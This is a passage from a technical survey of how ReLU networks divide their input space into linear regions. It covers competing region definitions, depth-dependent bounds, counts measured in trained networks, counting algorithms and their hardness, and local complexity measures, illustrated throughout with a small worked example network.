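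The boundaries can also show how many layers a function needs. For ReLU networks with rational weights and no biases, *Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks* (Fu, 2025) shows that one hidden layer suffices exactly when, after every piece of boundary is extended to a full hyperplane, the change of slope is constant along each hyperplane. The function max(0, x₁, x₂) fails this test. Its slope changes along the same Y as the boundary of t above, and on the line x₁ = 0 it changes for negative x₂ but not for positive x₂. Fu computes this function with two hidden layers, the first with three neurons and the second with one. Grillo and Montúfar prove more broadly that, for most architectures, an open set of parameters gives functions that no shallower ReLU network with generic parameters can compute, however wide it is.

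## Counting the regions of a network

The ReLU version of the diamond network has nine activation regions but only seven linear regions. Three of the activation regions compute the zero function and touch along whole edges, so they form a single linear region. Published counts can differ for the same reason, so readers need to know which kind of region was counted.

### Six definitions of a region

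Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, compared 22 papers and found six definitions that can give different numbers. Their networks have one output, so let the final layer of the diamond network compute

o = max(0, s) + 2 max(0, t).

| Signs of (x₁, x₂, s, t) | Output o |
|---|---|
| (+, +, +, +) | 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
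| (+, +, +, −) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| (+, +, −, +) | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| (+, +, −, −) | 0 |
| (−, +, +, −) | x₂ − 1 |
| (−, +, −, −) | 0 |
| (+, −, +, +) | 3x₁ − 1 |
| (+, −, −, +) | 2x₁ |
| (−, −, −, 0) | 0 |

The six definitions give three different counts for this one function.

| Definition | What makes one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activation region | All inputs with the same active neurons, even if they form only a line or a point | 9 |
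| 2. Proper activation region | The same, but only if the set has full dimension | 9 |
| 3. Convex region | A full-dimensional cell in the smallest polyhedral complex on whose cells the function is affine | 8 |
| 4. Open connected region | A largest open connected set on which the function is affine | 7 |
| 5. Closed connected region | A largest closed connected set of full dimension on which the function is affine | 7 |
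| 6. Affine region | A largest set of full dimension on which the function is affine, connected or not | 7 |

The convex count is 8 because the zero region is not convex. It has an interior angle of 225° at the origin, so it must be split into two convex pieces, for example along the negative half of the x₁ axis.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that the count never rises from one row of the table to the next, and small examples show where it can fall. Two ReLU neurons with pre-activations z and −z are both inactive where z = 0, so that hyperplane is a third region under the first definition but not under the second. The function max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. These are separate regions under the fourth definition, for a total of six, and a single region under the fifth, for a total of five. The function max(0, 1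 − |x|) is zero to the left of −1 and to the right of 1. These two intervals are separate regions under the fifth definition and one region under the sixth.

The first two definitions depend on the network's weights, and the other four depend only on the function it computes. If the output were max(0, s) + max(0, t), the nine cells would stay where they are, but the cells (+, +, +, +) and (+, −, +, +) would both compute 2x₁ − 1. The last three counts would then fall to six.

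Below, "activation region" has the second meaning and "linear region" the fourth. Stargalla and colleagues treat a neuron at exactly zero as inactive, so their count includes the negative quadrant, which Grigsby and Lindsey's definition leaves out.

### How folding multiplies regions

The diamond network gets its extra regions by folding, and each further layer can fold again. The function f(x) = |2x − 1| folds the interval from 0 to 1 at its midpoint and stretches the result back to full length, so each half maps onto the whole interval. Any pattern the next layer produces on this interval therefore appears in both halves of the input interval, as mirror images.

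One application of f has a breakpoint at ½. A second adds breakpoints at ¼ and ¾, where f(x) = ½, and a third adds four more, at ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞. After k applications there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 breakpoints and 2ᵏ pieces. Ten layers with one absolute-value neuron each give 1,024 pieces. The same ten neurons in a single layer give at most 11, because each adds at most one breakpoint. A ReLU network needs two neurons for each absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), so 20 neurons give 1,024 pieces in ten layers and at most 21 in a single layer.

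Montúfar and colleagues extend the idea to many inputs and to several folds in each layer. For example, the combination

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2) + max(0, 2x − 4)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and rises to 1 again at x = 3. Three neurons thus fold three unit intervals onto one. With d inputs, the construction divides each layer's neurons into d groups, one for each coordinate. A group of p neurons folds its coordinate p times, so the layer maps pᵈ cubes onto one. The last hidden layer cuts that single cube with hyperplanes in general position, and each cut reappears in every cube that the earlier layers folded onto it.

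For L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, none smaller than d, this gives a network with at least

⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ × R(n_L, d)

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and R(m, d) is the largest number of regions that m hyperplanes can make in d dimensions. With two inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons, the result is 64 × 64 × 64 × 137, about 36 million. A single layer of 64 neurons has at most 2,081.

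### Upper bounds

Inside one region of the earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are flat, so a layer of m neurons divides that region into at most R(m, d) pieces. The whole network therefore has at most

R(n₁, d) × … × R(n_L, d)

activation regions. For four layers of 16 neurons with two inputs, this is 137⁴, about 352 million. The diamond network with absolute values reaches its bound of 4 × 4 = 16.

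Inactive neurons can reduce the number of regions in a ReLU network because they remove dimensions. For example, a network with two inputs and two layers of two ReLU neurons can have at most 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11 pieces. Where both first-layer neurons are active, the second layer can make four pieces. Where only one is active, the first layer's output moves along a line, so the second layer can make at most three. Where neither is active, there is one piece. The network reaches 11 if the second layer applies ReLU to s = y₁ + 2y₂ − 2 and t = 2y₁ + y₂ − 2, where y₁ and y₂ are the first layer's outputs.

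Serra and colleagues published a general bound of this kind in 2018. It sums the products C(n₁, j₁) × … × C(n_L, j_L) over all lists of whole numbers j₁, …, j_L in which each entry is at most d and at most n_i − j_i for every earlier layer i. For the small example, the sum is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. When every layer is at least twice as wide as the input, as in the network with layers of 16, the condition on earlier layers excludes nothing and the bound equals the simple product. Stargalla and colleagues list later refinements, the most recent from 2025.

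### What typical networks have

The weights that produce millions of regions are not isolated points. Montúfar and colleagues note that a small enough change to the weights preserves all existing regions, so randomly drawn weights have some chance of reaching any count that the architecture allows. That chance may be tiny. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bound the average instead of the maximum. Consider a ReLU network with d inputs and N neurons in total, N being at least d. They prove that the expected number of activation regions in a sufficiently large cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

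(TN)ᵈ / d!

for a constant T. Depth does not appear in the formula. The theorem makes four assumptions about the random weights and biases:

- The weights have a joint probability density, so no exact relation between them has positive probability.
- The biases also have a density, even when all the weights and the other biases are given.
- At every input, the slopes of each neuron's pre-activation are moderate on average. A single constant limits all their moments.
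- The density of the biases never exceeds a fixed limit, so no bias concentrates near one value.

T depends only on the constants in the last two assumptions. The theorem also requires that no two connections share a weight. This excludes convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result to hold for them.

The reason is easiest to see with one input. As the input moves along an interval, a new region begins whenever a neuron's weighted sum crosses the level set by its bias. If the bias is random, the expected number of crossings is at most the maximum of its probability density times the total distance the weighted sum moves up and down. That distance is at most the typical slope times the length of the interval. So each neuron adds a limited number of regions per unit length on average, whatever its layer. Hanin and Rolnick's earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear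 Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), proves that the number of regions along a line grows linearly with the number of neurons, N. In d dimensions, it grows as Nᵈ.

The folding network gets around the bound by having steep slopes. The pre-activation of its tenth neuron has slope ±1,024, so it crosses zero 512 times over the unit interval as it moves back and forth between −1 and 1. Standard initialisation prevents slopes from growing this way by giving each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. In sufficiently wide networks, the slope constant then depends on depth only through the sum of 1/width over the layers.

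Nothing guarantees that these constants stay small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick tested whether they do. They trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, fell slightly, recovered, and changed little over 20 epochs. They then tried a task that should reward a large count, training networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in the plane. The theory predicts that these networks have about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training. The count grew with the number of points, but only by a small constant factor, until the task became too hard and training failed. The result was the same with different learning rates and initial weight scales.

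Counts that Gaines and Bi published in 2026 agree closely. They enumerated every region of small networks trained to separate three clusters of points. The table gives their average counts for networks with two inputs and layers of 16 neurons, next to the bounds above.

| Hidden layers | Maximum for one layer with as many neurons | Measured average | Reachable by folding | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
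| 1 | 137 | 137 | 137 | 137 |
| 2 | 529 | 541 | 8,768 | 18,769 |
| 3 | 1,177 | 1,141 | 561,152 | 2,571,353 |
| 4 | 2,081 | 2,128 | 35,913,728 | 352,275,361 |

The trained deep networks have about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons. Depth has more effect on how much the count varies. With one layer, the count is the same for almost all weights, while the counts for the networks with four layers had a standard deviation of 288. Hanin and Rolnick had predicted this without proving it. They conclude that depth may help more by making training easier than by letting networks express more complicated functions.

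### Forcing a network to use its regions

If random weights and ordinary training don't find the region-rich networks, one can restrict the weights to those that have many regions. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, do this for networks with one input and four neurons in each layer. Each layer computes a triangle function, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at a peak x = a and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two ReLU neurons suffice:

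T(x) = (1/a) max(0, x) − (1/(a − a²)) max(0, x − a).

With a = ¼, the weights are 4 and −16/3, and T(1) = 4 − (16/3)(¾) = 0. Each triangle covers the interval from 0 to 1 twice, so d layers produce a wave with 2ᵈ pieces wherever the peaks are, and training moves the peaks without changing that number.

A wave that oscillates this fast is a poor approximation to most functions, so the third neuron of each layer keeps a running weighted sum of the waves. The fourth carries a shrinking bias. The model for this is an older construction of x²:

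x² = x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …,

with all peaks at ½. After k waves, the sum has 2ᵏ pieces and a largest error of 1/4ᵏ⁺¹, so each extra layer makes the error four times smaller. Milkert and colleagues prove that for general peaks the output can have a continuous derivative in the limit of infinite depth only if the size of each wave follows a formula in the peaks. They use that formula throughout the restricted phase of training. Afterwards they release the weights and train them in the usual way, and from then on nothing guarantees 2ᵈ pieces.

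Milkert and colleagues fitted x³, x¹¹, a quarter of a sine wave and tanh(3x) using networks with five hidden layers, with 30 runs for each method. All four curves are convex or concave on the interval, as the construction requires. The best restricted network had a squared error between 25 and about 890 times smaller than the best network with standard initialisation. Comparing average errors would exaggerate the advantage, since about half of the standard networks collapsed when all the neurons in some layer went inactive. With only ten training points, the best error on points in between was still 43 times smaller for x³, but only about three times smaller for x¹¹.

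The advantage disappeared on a practical task. Milkert and colleagues replaced the final dense layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, with many copies of their network and retrained the classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The new version did better early in training, but both versions ended with similar accuracy, slightly above the original 73.3%. Milkert and colleagues suggest that image classification may not need very precise decision boundaries.

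### Counting in practice

The most complete method, by Gaines and Bi, moves between neighbouring regions. It starts with the activation pattern of any input, which defines the region by linear inequalities, one for each neuron. Some of these define walls of the region and the others are redundant. To test a neuron, the algorithm relaxes its inequality by 1 and solves a linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities, to check whether a point can now violate the original inequality. If so, the neuron's boundary is a wall, and reversing the neuron's sign in the pattern gives the pattern of the neighbouring region. The search continues until no new patterns appear.

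In the ReLU diamond network, the region (+, +, +, +) satisfies x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂. Relaxing the first inequality changes nothing, since the other three already force x₁ to be at least ½. Relaxing the second to x₂ ≥ −1 admits the point (2, −1), so x₂ = 0 is a wall and (+, −, +, +) is a neighbour. The method assumes generic weights, and it miscounts the regions of this network because t is zero throughout the negative quadrant. The search enters that quadrant with the pattern (−, −, −, −) from one side and (−, −, −, +) from the other, and t = 0 satisfies both, so it counts ten regions instead of nine.

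The search solves one linear program for each neuron in each region. Gaines and Bi found about 5 million regions in networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, so each network required over 300 million programs. Their largest enumerations took up to twelve hours on 32 processors. For a network with eight inputs and a single layer of 128 neurons, trained on Californian house prices, they stopped the search after 8 million regions, while the formula for general position gives about 1.5 trillion regions.

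Counting regions only on a two-dimensional slice of the input space avoids this growth. Every input on a plane has the form p + ua + vb, where the point p and the directions a and b are fixed, so on the plane the network is a function of only u and v. Hanin and Rolnick follow the layer-by-layer procedure on this plane, keeping a list of polygons and adding one neuron at a time. A neuron cuts a polygon in two if its pre-activation has opposite signs at two of the corners. For the ReLU diamond network on a large square, adding x₁, x₂, s and t in turn raises the count from 1 to 2, 4, 7 and 9.

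For typical networks, the number of polygons grows like N². The same method works on lines, where the count grows like N, and in three dimensions, where it grows like N³. A slice count is a poor estimate of the total number of regions. A first layer of 32 neurons with 784 inputs has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) regions, and a given plane misses nearly all of them.

Sampling requires the least computation of the counting methods. It runs the network on many inputs and counts the distinct activation patterns. The count is a lower bound, because sampling can miss small regions. In the ReLU diamond network, the triangle with signs (+, +, −, −) has area ¼, so a uniformly random point in the square [−2, 2]² lands in it with probability 1/64. A sample of 100 points misses the triangle about 21% of the time, but a sample of 500 almost never does. In high dimensions, nearly every sample may give a new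 pattern, in which case the count reflects the sample size rather than the number of regions.

All three methods find activation regions. To get linear regions, one merges neighbours that compute the same affine function, but only if they share a wall. Stargalla and colleagues found that a published algorithm by Wang also merges regions that touch only at a corner, so it doesn't compute what its author claimed.

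### How hard exact counting is

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and #P is the class of problems of counting such solutions. A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the class.

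Counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions. The difficulty comes from hyperplanes in special positions, since a formula gives the number of regions for hyperplanes in general position. For example, a network with three inputs can have hidden neurons with the boundaries x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and x₁ = x₃. We can draw the inputs as numbers at the corners of a triangle, with an arrow along each side from the smaller number to the larger. Each region then corresponds to one way of drawing the arrows without forming a circle. Two of the eight ways to draw the arrows form a circle, so there are six regions. The same construction works for any graph, and counting the circle-free arrow patterns of a graph is a known #P-hard problem.

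Whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region can be decided in polynomial time. Stargalla and colleagues group the neurons that share a hyperplane and check whether their changes of slope cancel. With two hidden layers, the same question is NP-complete. Their proof starts from a logical formula and builds a network whose output is positive only near inputs that encode a way of making the formula true. If the formula cannot be made true, the output is zero everywhere and the network has one linear region. For the same reason, there is probably no fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function.

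Approximating the number of linear regions is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues turn a formula with k solutions into a network with n inputs, three hidden layers and exactly 1 + k × 2ⁿ linear regions. A fast method that could reliably tell one region from at least 2ⁿ + 1 would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem. Nobody knows whether a fast approximation exists for networks with one hidden layer.

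Some cases remain manageable:

- Testing all 2ᴺ patterns of N neurons takes polynomial time for each pattern and little memory, so counting activation regions is feasible when N is small.
- If the number of inputs and the depth stay fixed, the product bound above grows only polynomially with the width, and so does the cost of listing every region.

These are worst-case results. Stargalla and colleagues note that trained networks seem to have fewer regions than the maximum, which might allow faster algorithms for them, but none of their theorems covers such networks.

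### How the regions fit together

Gaines and Bi study the connectivity graph, which has a node for each region and an edge between every two regions that share a wall. They prove that, for almost all weights, the regions of a deep network have on average at most 2d neighbours, whatever its width and depth. This is the same as the 1991 limit for hyperplane arrangements.

The proof adds one neuron at a time and shows that the number of walls never exceeds d times the number of regions. Suppose the new neuron's boundary has p flat pieces and crosses existing walls in q places. Each piece splits a region in two, which adds p regions. The pieces also add p walls, and the crossings add q more because each splits an old wall in two. The new boundary is a space of dimension d − 1, divided into p regions by q walls, so the same claim one dimension lower gives q ≤ (d − 1)p. The number of walls therefore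 grows by at most dp. Since each wall borders two regions, the average number of neighbours is at most 2d.

In Gaines and Bi's example, three lines divide the plane into seven regions with nine walls. A second-layer neuron then adds a closed ring of six pieces that crosses the lines six times, which makes 13 regions with 21 walls. Each wall separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours is 42/13, or about 3.2, below the limit of 2d = 4 for d = 2 inputs. In their trained networks, the average gets closer to the limit as the networks grow. With five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, the average was 9.80, against a limit of 10. Regions that contain training data tend to have more neighbours than the rest, often more than 2d.

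The diameter of the graph is the largest number of walls on a shortest route between two regions. Gaines and Bi bound it by (m + 1)^ℓ, where m is the width of the widest layer and ℓ is the number of hidden layers. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, because a straight line between two regions is one-dimensional in any input space. The line crosses each of the m₁ first-layer hyperplanes at most once, so it passes through at most m₁ + 1 first-layer regions. Inside each of those, it crosses each second-layer boundary at most once, and so on through the layers. For the diamond network with absolute values, the bound is 3² = 9 and the actual diameter is 5.

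For four layers of 16 neurons, the limit is 17⁴ = 83,521. The estimated diameters for two, three, four and five inputs were 81, 82, 76 and 71, while the number of regions rose from about 2,100 to 5 million. These estimates are midpoints between a lower and an upper bound, and they seem to be too high. For a single layer of 16 neurons they range from 19 to 23, although a straight line crosses at most 16 hyperplanes.

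The graph also gives a better measure of how far apart two inputs are than the number of signs in which their activation patterns differ. Suppose a first-layer neuron outputs |x₁| and a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation |x₁| − 1. The inputs x₁ = −2 and x₁ = 2 differ in only one sign, but every path between them crosses the three walls at −1, 0 and 1.

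## Measuring how densely boundaries lie around the data

The diamond network with absolute values has 16 activation regions regardless of where its data lie. If every input lies within 0.5 of (3, 1), the network is one affine function on the data, because the nearest boundary, the x₁ axis, is 1 away from that point. If the inputs cluster around the origin instead, they fall in eight regions.

The total number of regions doesn't reliably reflect the difficulty of the task either. Hanin and Rolnick's networks gained some regions as they memorised more random labels. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counted regions exactly in small networks with up to three inputs, and found fewer as the task became harder. Researchers therefore also measure how close the boundaries come to data points and how many lie nearby.

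### The distance to the nearest boundary

Within one activation region every pre-activation is affine, so the distance formula for a single layer still works. Write ∇z(x) for the gradient of a neuron's pre-activation, the list of its slopes with respect to the inputs. The neuron's distance is |z(x)| divided by the length of ∇z(x), and the smallest distance over all neurons is the distance from x to the nearest boundary. For the diamond network at (0.9, 0.4):

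| Neuron | Pre-activation | Length of gradient | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| s | 0.3 | √2 | 0.21 |
| t | 0.5 | √2 | 0.35 |

The nearest boundary belongs to neuron s. The distances computed for the other neurons may be wrong, since their boundaries may bend before reaching the points to which those distances are measured, but this never affects the minimum.

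Hanin and Rolnick prove in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that for random initial weights, the average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by N, the number of neurons. This is because the amount of boundary in a fixed volume is proportional to N. The inputs within ε of a boundary fill a layer about 2ε thick around it, so if ε is much smaller than 1/N, these layers take up little of the volume. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so the average describes few of the points. The measure also leaves out every boundary except the closest.

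### Counting the neurons that switch near a point

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, count all the boundaries that pass through a small neighbourhood. Their procedure for an input x has four steps:

1. Choose a radius r and P random directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another.
2. Step from x by r forwards and backwards along each direction. The 2P points reached are the corners of a cross-polytope, which is a square for P = 2 and an octahedron for P = 3.
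3. Run the corners through the first layer and count the neurons whose pre-activation is positive at some corner and negative at another.
4. Apply the activation, pass the corners on to the next layer and count again, until the last hidden layer.

The total is the local complexity at x, and averaging it over many data points gives a value for the network. Local complexity counts neurons, and Humayun and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the number of regions. Ten lines that cross a neighbourhood in the plane can divide it into 11 to 56 regions, depending on how they intersect.

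For the diamond network at (0.9, 0.4), with r = 0.45 and directions along the axes, the pre-activations are:

| Corner | x₁ | x₂ | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.35, 0.4) | 1.35 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| (0.45, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| (0.9, 0.85) | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| (0.9, −0.05) | 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

The neurons x₂ and s change sign, so the local complexity is 2. The local complexity can depend on the orientation of the directions. With r = 0.25 and the same directions, no neuron changes sign, so it is 0. If the directions turn by 45° at this radius, one corner lands beyond the boundary of s and the local complexity is 1.

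**Choosing r and P.** The default is r = 0.005 with P = 25 directions. Humayun and colleagues reduced r to 0.0001 for the deep image classifier ResNet18, trained on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs. These neighbourhoods are smaller than the radius suggests. A corner lies beyond a boundary at distance d only if r times the overlap exceeds d, where the overlap is the absolute value of the dot product of the unit vectors along the corner's direction and the perpendicular to the boundary. With 784 inputs, a random direction has a typical overlap of 1/√784 = 1/28, and the largest of 25 overlaps is usually about 0.08. So r = 0.005 usually reaches only boundaries within about 0.0004 of the point. With 200 directions the largest overlap rises only to about 0.10, which helps explain why the count levelled off when Humayun and colleagues added directions. For ResNet18 on the full ImageNet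 data, the procedure took about 28 seconds for 1,000 images on one graphics card.

**Distortion with depth.** In the first layer the count is exact, because a hyperplane cuts the cross-polytope only if it separates some of the corners. Later layers receive a bent neighbourhood, which the corners no longer fully describe. A change of sign between two corners still proves that a boundary lies between them, because each pre-activation is continuous, but a boundary can also pass through the neighbourhood without separating any corners. For example, in the diamond network at the origin with r = 1.5 and directions along the axes, the neighbourhood contains the whole diamond on which s is zero, yet s equals 0.5 at all four corners. The procedure therefore counts x₁, x₂ and t but misses s.

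A small radius makes such misses rarer, because few boundaries cross a small neighbourhood and every layer is affine between boundaries. To find out how small r must be, Humayun and colleagues joined every pair of corners except opposite ones by an edge, then measured the distances between corners along these edges after each layer. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the distances grew almost exponentially with depth for large radii but changed little for r up to 0.014.

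Humayun and colleagues first tested a random network with 50 layers of 400 neurons, no biases and no nonlinear activation. Every boundary passes through the origin of its layer's input space, and the procedure found all of them for radii from 0.0001 to 10, even with two directions. This is an easy test, because opposite corners have opposite pre-activations in every layer of this network.

The comparison with exact partitions is more informative. SplineCam, an earlier program by Humayun and colleagues, computes the exact regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. They trained a network with 200 neurons per layer on handwritten digits and, at 20 points in training, compared the two methods around 500 training images with r = 0.001. The two curves rose and fell similarly. One curve shows a count of regions and the other a count of neurons, so the agreement supports comparisons over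 time but provides little evidence about the values themselves. For a network with two inputs, they also ran the procedure on a 300 × 300 grid of points. Small radii reproduced the lines of the exact partition, and larger ones blurred them.

### The density of boundary per unit volume

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, use the same name for a different quantity, the amount of boundary per unit of volume. Boundary is measured by the number of breakpoints on a line, by length in a plane, and by area in space.

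For a fixed network, this density is uninformative at a single point x, because a small enough ball around x contains no boundary unless x lies exactly on one. Patel and Montúfar therefore shift the boundaries randomly by adding independent Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to the bias of every hidden neuron. Averaged over this noise, the amount of boundary in the ball divided by the ball's volume approaches a limit f(x) as the ball shrinks. The local complexity (LC) is the average of f(x) over the data.

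Their Theorem 2 expresses it as a sum over the hidden neurons:

LC = Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · φ(zᵢ(x)) · gᵢ(x) ].

- E is the average over the data points x and the noise.
- ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ is the length of the gradient of neuron i's pre-activation.
- φ(z) = exp(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) is the density of the noise. The pre-activation zᵢ here leaves out neuron i's own noise. (Patel and Montúfar write φ as the density of the noisy bias, which gives the same number.)
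- gᵢ(x) is 1 if neuron i affects the output at x, and 0 otherwise.

Neuron i's boundary passes through x if the neuron's noise equals −zᵢ(x), and φ measures how likely that is. A short segment of inputs of length h corresponds to a range of noise values of length ‖∇zᵢ‖h.

The last factor requires a path of active neurons from neuron i to the output. In the ReLU version of the diamond network, s and t are both −0.5 at (0, 0.5). The first-layer neuron x₁ switches there, but nothing after it is active, so the output's slope doesn't change. In a fully connected network, the condition fails only where a whole later layer is off. With random initial weights, a layer of 16 neurons is off at a given input with probability 2⁻¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000. In the wider of two networks trained on handwritten digits, Patel and Montúfar never found a neuron that failed the condition.

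Take a network with one input and one ReLU neuron with weight 2 and bias −6. Then z = 2x − 6, and the breakpoint is at x = 3. Let σ = 0.5 and let the data be the points 3, 3.25 and 4. The slope of z is 2 everywhere and the neuron always affects the output, so f(x) = 2φ(2x − 6).

| x | z | φ(z) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.798 | 1.596 |
| 3.25 | 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.968 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |

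The local complexity is the average of the last column, 0.855 breakpoints per unit of length. We can check this directly. Noise of δ moves the breakpoint by δ/2, so its position is Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.25. The density at 3 is 1.596.

To estimate the density of boundaries around the data, one adds random noise to the biases at each data point, runs the network, and computes every hidden neuron's pre-activation zᵢ and its gradient. The estimate is the sum of ‖∇zᵢ‖φ(zᵢ) over the neurons, averaged over several draws of noise and over the data. Patel and Montúfar omit the factor gᵢ from this sum, which makes the result an upper bound. With σ = 0.05, they mapped f for a two-input network they had trained to reproduce a picture of a rabbit, and the map resembled the exact pattern of boundaries. A larger σ spreads each boundary over a wider band. Adding noise to the weights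 as well gave a similar map.

The formula adapts a theorem from *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that averages over random initial weights and a fixed part of the input space. Since the amount of boundary grows with N, a wider network is likely to have a higher measured density before training. Patel and Montúfar also use their version to bound the average steepness of the network's output around the data.

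### Older measures: paths, spheres and shapes

Earlier researchers mostly counted how often the activation pattern changes along a path through the input space. As Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, the first such counts sampled the pattern at equally spaced points on the path. On the straight path from (0.9, 0.4) to (−0.9, 0.4) in the diamond network, s switches at x₁ = 0.6, t at 0.4 and the first neuron at 0. t and s switch again at −0.4 and −0.6, so the path crosses six regions. Sampling in steps of 0.6, at x₁ = 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9, finds only four of them.

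Gamba and colleagues avoid this by calculating where the next switch occurs. From (0.9, 0.4), s reaches zero after 0.3, t after 0.5 and x₁ after 0.9, so the first boundary is 0.3 away. The algorithm moves just past it, recalculates the slopes and repeats. Its smallest step was one millionth, and about 2% of the regions it found were that short or shorter.

*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) gives a formula for the expected number of switches in a random network, which can serve as a baseline for path counts. Suppose there is one input and every weight and bias has variance 1, apart from the usual rescaling by layer width. Between −1 and 1, a first-layer neuron then switches with probability ½, and a second-layer neuron in a wide network switches ⅓ times on average. Two layers of 64 neurons should therefore give 32 + 21.3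 = 53.3 switches, which make 54.3 pieces. Simulated networks had 53.9 pieces on average.

The baseline matters because the counts differ between paths even before training. Özkan and Hirsch used measurements of breast tumours and networks with two layers of 64 neurons. Before training, segments between two malignant cases crossed 46.5 boundaries on average and segments between a malignant and a benign case crossed 70.6, close to the predicted 47.1 and 71.0. Only the change from this starting point reflects learning, and in their networks the count rose for one kind of segment and fell for the other. They also counted switches and visible changes in the output's slope along each segment, and the two counts agreed on 159,094 of 159,100 segments.

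*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) uses a small sphere around a data point instead of a path, and computes an upper limit on the number of regions inside it. If no boundary reaches the sphere, the limit is exact and equals 1, so the paper also reports how many data points have such a sphere.

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) measure the regions' size and shape. As in older work, they cut the input space with a plane through three data points from different classes. They count the regions on this plane and record each one's area, number of edges and eccentricity. Eccentricity is √(1 − (short side/long side)²) for the smallest upright rectangle around the region, so it is 0 when that rectangle is a square. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) in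 the ReLU diamond network has area ¼, three edges and eccentricity √(1 − ¼) = 0.87.

These averages add less information to the region count than one might expect. In a window of fixed size, the average area is the window's area divided by the number of regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl compared four networks with two inputs and between 3,602 and 9,679 regions, and the number of regions times the average area was between 5.6 and 6.2 for all of them. The average number of edges was between 3.52 and 3.55, just under the limit of 4 for this average in a plane. The eccentricity depends on the orientation of the axes. A long, thin sliver with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0.9) scores 0 because it fits in a square box.

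### How the readings mislead

**Rescaling.** The single neuron above can be rewritten in ways that leave every prediction unchanged. The table gives each version's average reading over the three data points. The neuron count uses a radius of 0.3, and the density uses σ = 0.5.

| Version | Neurons within 0.3 | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.855 |
| Incoming weight and bias × 10, outgoing weight ÷ 10 | 0.67 | 5.32 |
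| Incoming weight and bias ÷ 10, outgoing weight × 10 | 0.67 | 0.155 |
| Inputs ÷ 10, incoming weight × 10 | 1 | 8.55 |

Rescaling the weights changes how far the noise moves the breakpoint. Making σ proportional to the length of each neuron's weight vector would fix this for one layer, but only partly in deeper networks, because dividing one neuron's outgoing weights changes the length of the next layer's weight vectors. Rescaling the data affects both measures, so r has to be chosen relative to the data, for example as a fraction of the typical distance between examples. The number of switches on a path between two examples is the same in all four versions.

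If the radius r is too large, the neighbourhood takes in boundaries that have little to do with the data point. Humayun and colleagues moved a neighbourhood away from the origin in a random network, which should lower the boundary count. With a larger r, the counts were higher and differed less between locations. A radius that is too small gives zero almost everywhere, so it is safest to repeat the measurement at several radii and check that the conclusion holds.

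**Boundaries with small slope changes.** Neither version of local complexity depends on how much the slope changes at a boundary. In the one-neuron example, the outgoing weight does not appear in f, so a breakpoint that changes the slope by 0.001 counts as much as one that changes it by 1,000. Gamba and colleagues propose absolute deviation as an alternative, which is the area between the network's output along a path and the straight line joining the output's values at the two ends. On the interval from 0 to 1, |2x − 1| has one breakpoint and an area of ½, since the line is constant at 1. A function on the same interval with 100 breakpoints, whose slope alternates between 0 and 0.001, has an area below 0.001.

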